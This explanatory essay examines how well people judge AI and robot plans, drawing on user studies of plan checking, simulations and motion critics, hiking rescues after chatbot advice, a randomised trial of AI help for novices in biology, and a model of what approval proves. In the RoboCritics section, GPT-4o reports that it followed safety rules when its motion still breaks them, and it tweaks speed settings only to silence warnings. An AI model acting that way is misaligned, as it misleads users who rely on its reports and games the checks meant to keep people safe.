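Users could not have found these errors by reading more carefully, because the errors were not in the plans. Users approve the text of a plan, and a separate process turns that text into actions. A user can therefore correctly approve a plan with the right flight date, and the assistant can still book another day.

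Better plans still led to correct outcomes more often, in 1.8 percent of cases with the worst plans (grades 1 and 2), 59 percent with middling ones and 67 percent with perfect ones. The small gap between the last two figures suggests that, once a plan was decent, the assistant's mistakes in carrying it out mattered more than the plan's remaining flaws. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the failure rate of a third does not apply to current assistants.

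The execution was also a simulation. The bank, the airline and the repair service were programs that accepted any properly formed request. In reality, the flight may sell out during booking, or the TV engineer may arrive with the wrong screen.

### Why the rates of false acceptance differ

People accepted wrong plans about 9 percent of the time for stacking blocks, perhaps 36 percent for the robot with two grippers, and 84 percent for the currency plan. The first two figures are estimates, but the differences are too large to be due to estimation error alone.

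One likely reason is that the tasks differed. The block stackers had to hand in a plan that worked, the robot's judges had to give a verdict, and He and colleagues' participants only had to say whether they trusted what they saw. The rewards differed in the same way. A valid plan for the blocks earned $1.50 more than an invalid one, which is a lot for half an hour's work at about $10 an hour. He and colleagues paid 5 pence for each perfect plan and each correct outcome, so participants who could change neither the plan nor the outcome could not affect their bonus, and answers about trust earned nothing.

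The flaws also differed. It is easy to see that a block never gets stacked, but the currency plan looks complete to anyone who has forgotten one sentence of the tutorial. Because the experiments differ in all these ways, we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the results. Separating their effects would require the same people to judge the same plans with and without solving the problem first.

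Someone who asks an assistant for help at home has something in common with each group. They stand to lose more than 5 pence if the plan fails, which should make them careful. But they rarely get a tutorial and, much like He and colleagues' participants, they usually receive a tidy list for a task they have not tried to solve themselves.

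## Judging what a robot can do

In the experiments so far, people could look up every rule that might make a plan fail. A robot rarely comes with a list of such rules. To judge its plan, a person has to know how far the robot can reach, how many things it can hold at once, how well it grips and how fast its arm moves. They also have to know what is in the room, including anything the robot's cameras missed.

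Most people have never had to learn such things, so they may guess from the robot's appearance or manner. *Singing the Body Electric* (2024) cites earlier work in which people expected talking robots to be better at handling objects, although the two abilities are unrelated. People can keep such mistaken ideas even after using the robot. Teaching seems to help. *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) reports an online study in which explaining technical concepts improved people's understanding of a robot.

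Knowing how often a robot succeeds gives people only limited help in predicting whether a particular attempt will succeed. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 101 people pictures of robots about to do 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the fridge. Participants rated their confidence that the robot would succeed, then watched a video of a real attempt. When they had an estimate of the robot's success rate, they predicted the outcome correctly 61.9 percent of the time. Always predicting success would have been correct about 66 percent of the time, because that was the robots' average success rate and the researchers chose videos of successes and failures to match the real rates.

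That comparison is a little unfair to the participants because the researchers counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. Still, the participants showed signs of overconfidence. When they were most confident, the average estimated success rate was only about 76 percent. Many wanted information beyond a success rate, such as how the robot tends to fail, how strong it is and how fast it works. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a robot put soup cans on a shelf, and one worried about a can landing on their ceramic tiles.

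Someone has to compare a plan with the robot's body to find out that the plan is impossible for that robot, because a success rate can't show this either.

### Plans that need a second arm

Gauthier and colleagues studied how well people make this comparison and whether watching a simulation helps. Their system, PerceptTwin, builds the simulation from a map that the robot makes of its surroundings. For each object, the map contains a written description, photographs and a point cloud, a set of points that the robot's sensors measured on the object's surface.

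PerceptTwin gives every object a 3D model, either the closest match in a database or a new one generated from the photographs, and uses the point cloud to place it. It then uses a language model to determine which of the robot's skills apply to each object, given the robot's height and number of arms. A scene of about 30 objects took about five minutes with the database and about an hour with generated models.

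The program then runs the plan and acts as a verifier, checking preconditions that the researchers wrote by hand. If one is false, the program stops with an error message. A language model, which the researchers call the judge, compares the scene before and after the plan and decides whether the result fits the task. This is the model that flagged the knife in the vegetable example.

In the user study, 93 people predicted whether plans would succeed. Alongside a picture of the scene, they saw either a video of the point cloud from several angles or a video of the plan running in PerceptTwin. There were five plans:

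| Scene | Plan | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Reorder a tower | Succeeds |
| Blocks | Reorder a tower | Runs to the end, but the result is wrong |
| Blocks | Pick up all the blocks before putting any down | Impossible with one arm |
| Cones | Put a tall cone on top of a dumpster | Impossible because the robot is too short |
| Kitchen | Put a mug in a fridge, picking it up before opening the door | Impossible with one arm |

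Gauthier and colleagues say the first two plans test logic, because every action runs and only the final state is in doubt. They say the other three test consistency, because each plan breaks a precondition or has another structural fault. People predicted both kinds more accurately after watching the simulation, but the improvement was statistically significant only for consistency.

The paper reports an improvement for consistency of up to 18 percent on average. It gives accuracy rates only in a chart. The abstract on Gauthier and colleagues' project web page closely matches the paper's but gives the improvement as up to 8 percent, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

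The gain still implies a minimum rate of false acceptance. All the consistency plans were impossible, so every wrong answer was a prediction that an impossible plan would succeed. If the gain was 18 percentage points, accuracy without the simulation was at most 82 percent, so people expected at least 18 percent of the impossible plans to work. With the web page's figure, the minimum is 8 percent. The true rate could be much higher than either.

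The study doesn't show that the simulation taught anyone to judge what a one-armed robot can do, because the video could include the error message and people may simply have read that the plan had failed. The point cloud video did not show the plan being carried out, so its viewers had to find the fault themselves. Chen and colleagues' experiment had the same imbalance, since people given accurate explanations could learn about the fault from them.

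Participants knew the robot had one arm, but Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people still read "pick up" as a human action. This fits the earlier argument that readers imagine carrying out a plan with their own body. It remains a hypothesis because nobody tested the same plans with a two-armed robot or with less familiar action names.

The language models that wrote plans made similar mistakes. Their instructions said that the robot had a single arm, but when they had to plan how to put a bell pepper in a cooler, their plans failed mainly because the preconditions for a step were not met. Gauthier and colleagues think the models may have learned the same habit from human-written text. If so, human checks are weakest on the plans that the model is most likely to get wrong, and approval by both the model and the user is weaker evidence that a plan will work than it seems.

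Error messages helped the models improve their plans. GPT-5 succeeded with 24 percent of its first plans and 88 percent after up to five rounds of feedback from PerceptTwin. For the smaller GPT-5 Mini, success rose from 8 to 48 percent. These figures exclude one task that no safe plan could complete. The models are no longer the newest, but the result suggests that a simulation can help correct a plan before the user sees it, as well as show the user what the plan does.

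### Faults that appear only in the motion

A plan can satisfy all of PerceptTwin's preconditions and still be dangerous, because a step such as "go to the table" doesn't specify how fast the arm moves or what it passes on the way. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to check for such faults. The user describes a job in a chat window, and GPT-4o writes a program for a robot arm. A simulation runs the program and records each joint's angle, each part's position and the distances between parts over time.

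Five small checking programs, called critics, then examine the recording. The researchers based them on an earlier model of what robotics experts look for.

| Critic | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Space use | The arm sweeps through more than half of its permitted space (warning) or leaves it (error) |
| Collision | The gripper comes too close to an object (warning) or hits it (error) |
| Joint speed | Part of the arm moves faster than recommended (warning) or faster than the robot's limit (error) |
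| Gripper pose | The gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point, so it could spear someone |
| Pinch points | Parts of the arm come close enough together to trap a hand |

The speed critic shows why these faults are hard to find by reading. If a part of the arm is at position p₁ at one moment and p₂ a time Δt later, its speed is

v = ‖p₂ − p₁‖ / Δt

A part that travels 30 centimetres in a fifth of a second moves at 1.5 metres per second, above the 1 metre per second that one of the system's warnings recommends. The program a user reads contains commands such as "move to this point", but not the positions of every part along the way. Even a robotics expert would have to run the program or calculate the motion to find the speed.

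When a critic finds a fault, the user sees a message that explains it and suggests a remedy, such as slowing the arm down, which makes the job take longer. They can edit the program by chatting with GPT-4o or press a "Fix" button, which sends the critic's message to GPT-4o and returns a revised program. They can then read the new version and watch it in the simulation before sending it to the real arm.

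A simpler design gives GPT-4o the same rules and tells it to check its own work. Kim and colleagues tried this on three tasks and scored the programs from 0 to 10. Programs averaged 6.3 when the rules were only in the prompt and 7.7 when the critics examined the motion. Both methods scored 8 on one task, so the advantage came from the other two. With the rules only in the prompt, GPT-4o's output often included claims that it had followed them, for instance by reducing the speed "to enhance safety", when the motion still broke them. A user who relied on these claims would have approved those programs.

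In the user study, 18 people aged 19 to 68 had ten minutes for each of three tasks. Half of them could use the critics. The researchers scored each finished program by giving it two points for every critic that found no problem, one for a warning and none for an error.

| Task | Score with critics (of 10) | Score without critics (of 10) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | 0.026 |
| Sorting apples | 6.67 | 5.44 | 0.027 |
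| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | 0.221 |

People with critics wrote better programs on the two easier tasks and did not find the work significantly more demanding. The difference on the breakfast task was larger but could easily be due to chance, because scores varied widely and each group had only nine people.

These scores favor the critics, because the same five that advised one group also graded everyone's work. The scores also don't measure whether the apples ended up in the right box. One participant complained that a fix left the robot stuck avoiding an object it should have passed above. So a safer program may be further from doing its job, and the user has to notice this without a critic's help.

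Programs written with the critics still lost more than three points on average. Each of the five critics could deduct at most two, so a typical program must have had problems with more than one of them. Pinch points were especially hard to fix. In Kim and colleagues' own tests, five attempts often weren't enough, partly because GPT-4o had few commands to work with. When the problem was speed, GPT-4o kept lowering the speed setting until the warning disappeared, without changing the movement itself.

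Some participants stopped checking once they could press a button to apply automatic fixes. One said, "I didn't really analyze it or take it in." Another wasn't concerned about joint speed because they assumed the robot would work behind a barrier. Users also chose which critics to switch on, and they cared most about collisions, which are easy to picture. Someone who has never heard of a pinch point may not think to check for one. The critics can find such faults without the user's expertise, but the user still has to decide whether they matter.

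### Why cleaning a tray was easier

Non-experts did better in a study reported in *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and Ajoudani, 2025). Ten people, four of them new to robot programming, used spoken requests to improve a robot's plan for cleaning a tray. All ten ended up with a working plan, after an average of 2.4 requests.

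The robot's first plan came from a video of a person wiping the top part of a tray with a sponge. The system turned the movement into a few positions, each described in words, such as "top-left corner, touching". Because of tracking errors, some descriptions wrongly had the sponge hovering above the tray or pushing below its surface. Participants had to get the robot to clean the whole tray. They spoke to GPT-4o, read the revised plan and could restore the previous version.

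The participants made 24 requests in total. They were satisfied with the response to 17, partly satisfied with 4 and dissatisfied with 3. In those three cases, they noticed that the revised plan didn't make sense, went back to the earlier version and tried again. The four newcomers needed 2.5 requests on average and the others 2.3, so experience made little difference to the number of requests needed.

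This contrasts with He and colleagues' experiment, in which letting people edit an assistant's plans made them slightly worse. One reason is that Merlo and colleagues' participants knew the first plan was inadequate, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust it and had no perfect plan to spoil. They also practised first on another task.

The faults were also easy to see in the text. The plan used the word "above", and most people know that a sponge has to touch a tray to clean it. The tray had nine named points, so participants could check the steps against them and notice that both bottom corners were missing. People seem to be better at noticing missing parts than conflicts between steps. A missed corner stays dirty but doesn't stop the robot from reaching the next one, whereas a one-armed robot that picks up the mug too early can't continue.

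GPT-4o also filled in details that users left out. When Merlo and colleagues tried the same kind of task themselves and told GPT-4o that the robot was cleaning a tray, it corrected all the wrong heights at once and made the arm more yielding. Two participants got a complete plan without naming every point, using requests as general as "complete the cleaning".

People saw the revised plan after every request, which let them catch GPT-4o's mistakes. They saw only a readable description of the movement, and Merlo and colleagues suggest adding a simulator. The description worked because wiping a tray is simple enough to picture from a list of corners.

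Pouring water is harder to picture. Merlo and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct pouring plan and 20 requests to pour more or less water, and judged 17 of its changes satisfactory. When asked to stop before the glass got too full, GPT-4o made the robot take longer to tilt the jug back upright, which would, if anything, let more water out. A reader would see only one changed number and would have to imagine the water to realize the change was wrong.

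The study had no comparison group and no task the robot couldn't do. It shows that beginners can repair a plan when its faults are obvious and its steps are familiar. We can't infer from it how often they would approve a plan whose fault depends on the robot's reach or grip.

### What a simulation leaves out

Gauthier and colleagues recall an old saying among roboticists that simulations are "doomed to succeed". A simulated robot meets only the obstacles that a person or program put into the simulation. PerceptTwin takes everything from the robot's map, so if the camera couldn't see a glass behind the kettle, the simulated arm can sweep through that spot without breaking anything. Kim and colleagues entered every object's position by hand, so if someone then moved a box, their simulation would not show the change.

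An object may also be in the map but look or behave differently in the simulation. PerceptTwin's database search replaced a van with a pickup truck in one scene. A robot planning to put something on the van's roof would then practise on the pickup's roof instead.

Both systems mostly leave out grip. PerceptTwin's preconditions for picking up an object don't cover a mug that is too heavy, too wide for the gripper or wet. Kim and colleagues used fixed gripping commands that don't adjust to an object's shape. A plan can therefore pass either simulation and still fail when the real robot drops something.

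Force can also be hard to judge from a simulation. When Merlo and colleagues ran the uncorrected tray plan on a real arm, the arm pushed the sponge toward a point below the tray's surface, pressing with more than 60 newtons, about the weight of a 6-kilogram object. A simulation that tracks only positions might show the sponge slightly out of place, which looks much less serious than an arm pressing that hard on a tray. A simulator that models contact between objects could calculate the force, but it would need data on the stiffness of the tray and the arm.

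Some events in the simulation aren't visible. PerceptTwin can't change the appearance of the models it builds, so after a robot slices an onion, the onion still looks whole. The program records the onion as sliced, and the judge can read that record. A person watching the video has to assume the slicing worked, or may wrongly conclude that it failed.

These gaps mostly make a simulation too generous, but it can also be too strict. In one of PerceptTwin's tests, the judge twice marked a tower of blocks as incorrect because it wasn't inside a box, although the task didn't require that. A user who followed the judge would have rejected a good plan.

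### Can a convincing video mislead people?

When a plan fails in simulation, there is usually a reason the user can check, such as the robot's hand already being full. Success is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the plan avoided the problems the simulation includes. But a smooth video of a robot putting a mug in a fridge may well be more persuasive than a list of steps, and it might lead someone to dismiss doubts they had about the list.

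Whether this makes people worse off depends on how many faults the simulation reveals. Suppose people accept a share f of faulty plans when they see only the text, and the simulation exposes a share s of the faults. If people simply believe the video, they accept every faulty plan that the simulation lets through, so the video reduces false acceptance only if

1 − s < f

By the earlier estimate, people accepted perhaps 36 percent of the faulty plans for the robot with two grippers. A simulated video would have helped them if it exposed more faults than the roughly 64 percent they already caught. A simulator with the right rules exposes every fault that breaks one of those rules. But a simulator without friction won't show a mug slipping out of the gripper, so if that is the usual fault, people who trust the video will accept every plan that has it.

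Gauthier and colleagues' user study couldn't detect this effect. The correct answers appear to come from PerceptTwin's own rules rather than from a real robot, so the video always matched them, and participants could answer every question correctly by believing it.

AI-generated videos may carry a greater risk. Video world models are AI models that take a picture and an instruction and generate a video of a robot carrying out the instruction. They learn from other videos how scenes usually change, and need no written list of preconditions. In *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test*, Fan, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell such videos from real ones. They also used a second program to convert generated videos into movements for a real robot, which attempted nine tasks. The robot succeeded almost 0 percent of the time with most of the video models,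 and 40.74 percent of the time with the best one.

The video models aren't responsible for every failure, because the program that converts video into movements can also make mistakes. However, *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) cites a benchmark that found a similar, persistent gap between how good such videos look and how useful they are to a robot. *EVA* (2026) tries to narrow the gap by converting each generated video into arm movements and penalizing those that are jerky or exceed the robot's limits on speed and acceleration. Like the critics' approach, this is necessary because a viewer can't easily tell from a video that an arm is accelerating faster than its motors allow.

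These studies show that an attractive generated video can be useless to a robot. None of them asked people to approve a plan after watching one, so they don't show whether such videos lead people to accept plans that fail. Researchers could test this by collecting plans that succeed in a simulation but fail on a real robot, then showing some people only the text and others the text with the video. If the second group approved more of the plans, the video would be causing the additional mistakes. The plans would have to fail for reasons a careful reader could find in the text, such as the weight of a full pan, so that both groups had a fair chance of rejecting them.

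## AI plans that lay people carried out

In the experiments described so far, people who approved a bad plan lost a small bonus at most, but hikers who act on a chatbot's advice can endanger themselves. Since 2025, rescue teams in California, Poland and British Columbia have helped several people down from mountains after trips planned partly with a chatbot. Accounts of these trips come mainly from rescuers and journalists, who mostly paraphrase the chatbot's advice instead of quoting it.

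### Sixteen hours up Mount Shasta

At the end of August 2026, three 20-year-old novices set out to climb Mount Shasta, a 4,322-metre volcano in northern California. They told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for information about the route and what to pack, according to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). They camped at about 2,560 metres and left for the summit at 3 a.m. the next day with daypacks.

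The climbers expected the ascent to take eight hours, an estimate that Complex attributes to Gemini. That would have put them on the summit at 11 a.m., an hour before noon, when the sheriff's office tells climbers to turn back wherever they are. They arrived at about 7 p.m. and started down in the dark. An hour later they phoned the sheriff's dispatchers for directions but still strayed into a steep canyon, where one of them fell and injured his knee. They spent the night there, and Forest Service rangers reached them in the morning.

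Anyone who checked the eight-hour estimate with Naismith's rule would have found it generous. The rule allows about three hours for the climb of about 1,760 metres from the party's camp, and even a distance of 10 kilometres would add only two more. But the rule does not account for thin air or loose rock. The party needed to gain 220 metres an hour and managed about 110. If they climbed at a steady pace, they were still some 770 metres below the summit at noon.

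By then they could see that the plan had failed, and they themselves decided to carry on. ABC News does not report whether Gemini's responses had mentioned the noon rule.

The sheriff's office also says Gemini advised them to bring far less food and water than they needed, "especially when their planned 8 hour ascent became a multi-day ordeal". The time estimate explains part of this error, because food for a day's climb won't last for more than 24 hours away from camp. Neither ABC News nor CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta* gives the amounts, so we can't tell whether Gemini's list would have been enough for the trip as planned.

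FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* reports that, according to the Forest Service, the climbers used YouTube and a smartphone app as well as Gemini. A FOX Weather caption reproduced on Gondola identifies the app as AllTrails, which many hikers use to find routes, and adds that the climbers' navigation phone died and their backup battery failed.

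The sheriff's office recommends calling the local ranger station before a climb. A ranger could have told the hikers how long novices usually take, and might have asked about their fitness. *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026) quotes Nick Meyers, who manages the Forest Service's climbing and avalanche centre on the mountain. He gave the hikers credit for trying to do some research, then added, "But I think they kind of turned their brains off." One of the hikers admitted something similar to reporters.

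### A shortcut for climbers

On 4 July 2026, two Lithuanian hikers in the Polish Tatras asked ChatGPT for a quicker way to the Valley of the Five Polish Lakes, and it suggested a ledge called the Świnicka Ławka. They got stuck on a north face, in terrain for climbers, and a helicopter rescued them. This account comes from TOPR, the volunteer rescue service for the Tatras, as quoted in naTemat's *Zapytali AI o skrót w Tatrach. Musiał lecieć po nich śmigłowiec*. TOPR does not say whether the hikers were on the ledge when they got stuck or had missed it.

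The ledge exists, and according to Мой ГОРОД's *Туристы доверились ChatGPT и потерялись в горах*, a report from Kazakhstan, climbers use it to cross the face and to leave climbing routes, and texts written for them describe it as relatively easy. That description was accurate for readers with ropes and training, but these two had neither. The report suggests that ChatGPT combined information for hikers with information for climbers. This is a guess, but it would explain how the advice could be built from true statements and still be wrong.

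Someone who has never heard of the Świnicka Ławka can't tell from its name that it requires climbing. The hikers could have checked the suggestion against a map of marked trails, since the route left the marked path.

Journalists later asked the chatbot to assess its advice, and it said it should not have sent the hikers that way. This is weak evidence that the hikers could have got a warning by asking the same question, because the journalists already knew the answer and may have cued it, as the questioners of the horse Clever Hans did.

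### Two accounts of Crown Mountain

A third rescue went viral as a story about AI, but the hiker disputes that story. On Saturday 3 October 2026, a 16-year-old set out alone from Grouse Mountain, near Vancouver, for Crown Mountain, a difficult hike of seven or eight hours. He ended up on a ledge of the Widowmaker Arete, a roped climbing route, and could not go up or down. Rescuers reached him by rope and moved him to a place where a helicopter could lift him out.

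In NDTV's *16-Year-Old Hiker Rescued After AI-Planned Route Leaves Him Stranded On Cliff*, search manager Paul Markey said that the teenager had planned the trip with Anthropic's Claude, and that Claude had directed him onto the difficult route. An early report, *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* (Haro, 2026), described a route over Crown Pass, up an area called Crater Slabs and through a gully called Crown Couloir, after which Claude supposedly sent him far off course.

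The teenager told CBC News that this was wrong. Haro's follow-up, *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame* (2026), reports that the teenager had spent three days working out the route with Google Maps and AllTrails, and had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack. El Ágora's *Joven de 16 años queda atrapado en peligrosa montaña* (2026) adds that he mistook the Widowmaker for Crown Couloir and considers the mistake his own.

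In both versions, he was heading for Crown Couloir. If so, his intended route may have been sound, whichever tool suggested it, and he made his mistake while following it. Approving the plan would then not have been a false acceptance. But if Claude directed him onto the Widowmaker, the plan contained a step he could not do. We could tell which happened only from his conversation with Claude.

Either way, he most needed to check his position. He could have compared his location with the route as soon as the ground became steeper than he expected. Having a good map doesn't guarantee that a hiker will do this. Popular Science's *A teen used AI to plan a hiking route* reports that rescuers such as Markey recommend AllTrails over AI, but the teenager had already used AllTrails to plan, and the party on Mount Shasta apparently had too.

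He hiked regularly and trained at rock climbing several times a week. This experience may have kept him going on ground where another hiker would have turned back, although he had brought only hiking equipment.

### Places that do not exist

In rural Peru, a trekking guide named Miguel Angel Gongora Meza overheard two tourists discussing their plan to walk alone to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". In *AI is sending people to places that don't exist*, he recalls that they showed him a screenshot, "confidently written and full of vivid adjectives". The canyon does not exist, and its name combined two places unrelated to the description. The tourists had spent nearly $160 to get to a country road without a guide or a destination.

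No plan could have worked here because the destination doesn't exist. A nonexistent destination is also the easiest of the faults for a lay person to find, since they only need to look up the full name on a map or ask someone local. The same check would have falsely reassured the hikers in the Tatras, because their ledge was real.

Looking up a name also works only if the second source is independent of the first. Far & Wide's *The Beautiful Vacation Spot You Saved on Instagram Is Actually Fake* describes "Weldborough Hot Springs", a forest retreat in Tasmania that a tour company's blog promoted in 2025. The springs did not exist, and the company later admitted that it had outsourced the AI-written content. If a chatbot had suggested the springs, a tourist who checked that blog would have found the same false information.

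### Where the plans went wrong

In an earlier, simpler case near Vancouver, two hikers who had used ChatGPT and Google Maps ran into snow on Unnecessary Mountain in April 2025. Squamish Reporter's *Lions Bay SAR warns against using ChatGPT after rescue* (2025) says they became unsteady on the way down. Landymore's *Wrong Trail* reports that they were wearing flat-soled sneakers, so the rescuers brought them boots and ski poles.

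| Trip | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Shasta | The ascent took 16 hours instead of 8 | Too little time, food and fitness, although the route led to the summit |
| Tatras | The shortcut crossed climbing terrain | A step that required skills and equipment the hikers lacked |
| Crown Mountain | The hiker was on a climbing route and thought he was in a gully | Disputed: either a mistake in following the plan or a step he could not do |
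| Humantay | The canyon does not exist | A goal that no plan could reach |
| Unnecessary Mountain | There was snow on the trail | Missing equipment |

The problem with each of these plans was a fact about the place or the people, such as how fast the Shasta party climbed or what the Unnecessary Mountain hikers wore on their feet. None of the plans seems to have failed because its steps were in the wrong order or undid one another, which is the main difficulty in stacking blocks. The cases therefore illustrate McCarthy's endless list of preconditions better than Kambhampati's point about assembly. This may be partly because a day's hike has few steps that could interfere with each other.

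### Do chatbots cause more rescues?

Six weeks after the Gemini party's climb, two hikers aged 19 and 20 phoned for help from Mount Shasta. They had planned a day hike but could not get down before night, and they lacked the food, water and clothing to stay out. Their phones died, they lost the trail, and searchers found them the next afternoon between cliffs in a gulch. Almost everything that went wrong for the Gemini party also happened to them, but *Two Utah hikers rescued after perilous, freezing 36-hour trek on Mt. Shasta* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) does not mention a chatbot.

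Other climbers have also had trouble on Clear Creek, the Gemini party's route. In August 2025, one fell and was seriously injured after he and his partner became disoriented on the way down. CBS News' *Injured hiker airlifted from Mt. Shasta after serious fall near ice sheet* (2025) quotes a sergeant who said this was the sixth call from that side of the mountain in a couple of weeks. The article doesn't mention AI either. Some of these people may have used a chatbot and nobody asked them about it, but hikers can make the same mistakes without one.

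Older software has misled people in similar ways. *A Hiker Is Lucky to Be Alive After Following a Fake Trail* reports that two people in two months needed rescue from Mount Fromme, in British Columbia, after they followed a trail that existed only on Google Maps. Antena 3's *Un băiat care a plecat pe munte* describes the rescue in July of three people who had relied on Google Maps for the walking time on another trail in the province. The app gave a little over five hours for a route that often takes up to 14, a larger error than the one in the Mount Shasta estimate.

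Rescue totals do not show a surge. Meyers told Peterson that his office averages a dozen rescues a year and that 2026 looked like an average year. Wyoming's search and rescue teams had received 312 calls by about late October 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in all of 2024. If calls came in evenly through the year, the 2026 total would be about 386, well below 2025 but slightly above 2024.

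AI use rose quickly over the same period. At Grand Teton National Park, in Wyoming, the share of visitors who said they used AI for travel information went from zero to 26 percent in about a year. If following a chatbot were extremely dangerous, the totals might already show it. They could easily hide a smaller effect, though. Suppose a share a of hikers uses AI, and this multiplies their risk of needing rescue by R. The total number of rescues then changes by a factor of

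1 + a(R − 1)

If a, the share of visitors who use AI for travel information, is 0.26 and AI doubles their risk, rescues rise by 26 percent. On Mount Shasta, that means three more a year. Chance alone typically changes a yearly count of 12 by about √12, or 3.5, so an average year could occur whether AI doubled the risk or had no effect. A 26 percent rise would not stand out in Wyoming either, where calls rose by 24 percent between 2024 and 2025 and then seem to have fallen again. The effect on the totals would probably be smaller still, because many of the visitors who use AI for travel information must be asking about hotels or opening times.

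News reports can't show the size of the effect, because a chatbot's involvement makes an ordinary rescue newsworthy. TOPR helped 55 people in the first week of July, and the two who had used ChatGPT made the news in Lithuania (Lrytas, *Lietuvių žygis kalnuose baigėsi gelbėjimo operacija*, 2026), Romania and Kazakhstan. Hikers who follow a chatbot's plan and return safely don't make the news. Incident databases have the same bias. OECD's *AI Hiking Recommendation Leads to Rescue of Unprepared Hiker in Zhejiang* (2026), for example, comes from a database of AI incidents and hazards, which wouldn't include hikers who got lost using a paper map.

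To measure an effect, rescue teams would have to ask every party they help whether it used AI and for what. Researchers would then put the same questions to a sample of parties who walked the same routes and got back unaided. If u is the share of rescued parties that used AI and v is the share among the others, the two groups can be compared by the odds ratio

OR = [u / (1 − u)] / [v / (1 − v)]

A ratio of 1 means AI use was equally common in both groups. If 26 percent of the parties that were not rescued used AI, and AI doubled the odds of needing rescue, about 41 percent of the rescued parties would have used it. With a large comparison group, researchers would need about 70 rescued parties to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. Collecting that many cases would take about six years on Mount Shasta but only a few months in Wyoming.

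They would also have to account for experience, since novices may be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to get lost. Keeping the conversations would help show whether hikers had followed the advice. Even then, the survey could not show what the same people would have done without AI. Some might have trusted the five-hour estimate from Google Maps. Researchers can address this problem by choosing at random who gets to use AI.

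### A randomised trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a similar trial with laboratory work instead of hiking. It tested whether language models help beginners acquire biological skills that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks in a real laboratory, with training only in safety and the use of language models. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from.

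The main measure was whether someone completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a benefit.

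Other results are weak evidence that AI helped somewhat. People with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a considerable benefit, no effect or a modest harm. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. The group seems to have found it easier to get started and make progress than to finish.

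One task, in which participants had to work out which materials they needed and request them, suggests why. The models often answered such questions incorrectly. Participants with AI sent their first requests sooner than those without it, but asked for the right materials about as often. This is the trial's closest evidence of false acceptance, since someone who requests the wrong materials on a model's advice presumably believed it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong or incomplete answer, or to know what to ask next. The trial did not test this because it had no expert group.

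Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so their models had only a beginner's description of what was on the bench. But on the one task where the researchers could examine the effect of usage, heavier users were not significantly more successful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show how a skilled person holds and moves things, which a list of instructions tends to leave out.

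The trial measured how well people follow AI guidance, not how well they judge a finished plan. Participants could repeat a task as often as they liked and ask the model about each failure, so a wrong answer usually wasted time and materials, whereas on a mountain it may leave no chance to try again. The models are also out of date. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, became available to participants only about two weeks before the end, and stronger models have since replaced it, so a new trial might find a larger benefit.

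Hong and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the models. Between weeks two and eight, people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people who did not have it became more convinced that it would have helped.

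## When a person's approval is good evidence

A novice's approval can still be good evidence that a plan will work. Its strength depends on how often the planner produces valid plans and how much more likely the novice is to accept a valid plan than an invalid one. With estimates of both, we can calculate the chance that an accepted plan is valid.

### How much approval adds

Let p be the planner's base rate, the share of its plans that are valid. Suppose a checker accepts a share a of the valid plans and a share b of the invalid ones, so that b is the rate of false acceptance. Then a share pa of all plans is valid and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b is invalid but accepted. The share of accepted plans that are valid is

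V = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If 30 of 100 plans are valid, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the valid plans and 30 percent of the invalid ones, the checker will accept 27 valid plans and 21 invalid ones. Of the 48 accepted plans, 56 percent are valid. That is much better than the 30 percent among all the plans, but someone who carries out every plan they accept will still fail almost half the time.

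| Base rate p | Valid plans accepted, a | Invalid plans accepted, b | Accepted plans that are valid (%) | Rejected plans that are valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 56 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 79 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 96 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30 | 30 |

Writing the formula in terms of odds separates the planner's contribution from the checker's:

V / (1 − V) = [p / (1 − p)] · [a / b]

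Approval multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by a/b, which is 3 in the first row and 9 in the second. If a equals b, as in the last row, approval doesn't change the odds, however sure the checker feels. This was the case for the assistant users who trusted flawed and perfect plans equally often. For the robot with two grippers, the rough estimates give a ratio of about 2.4.

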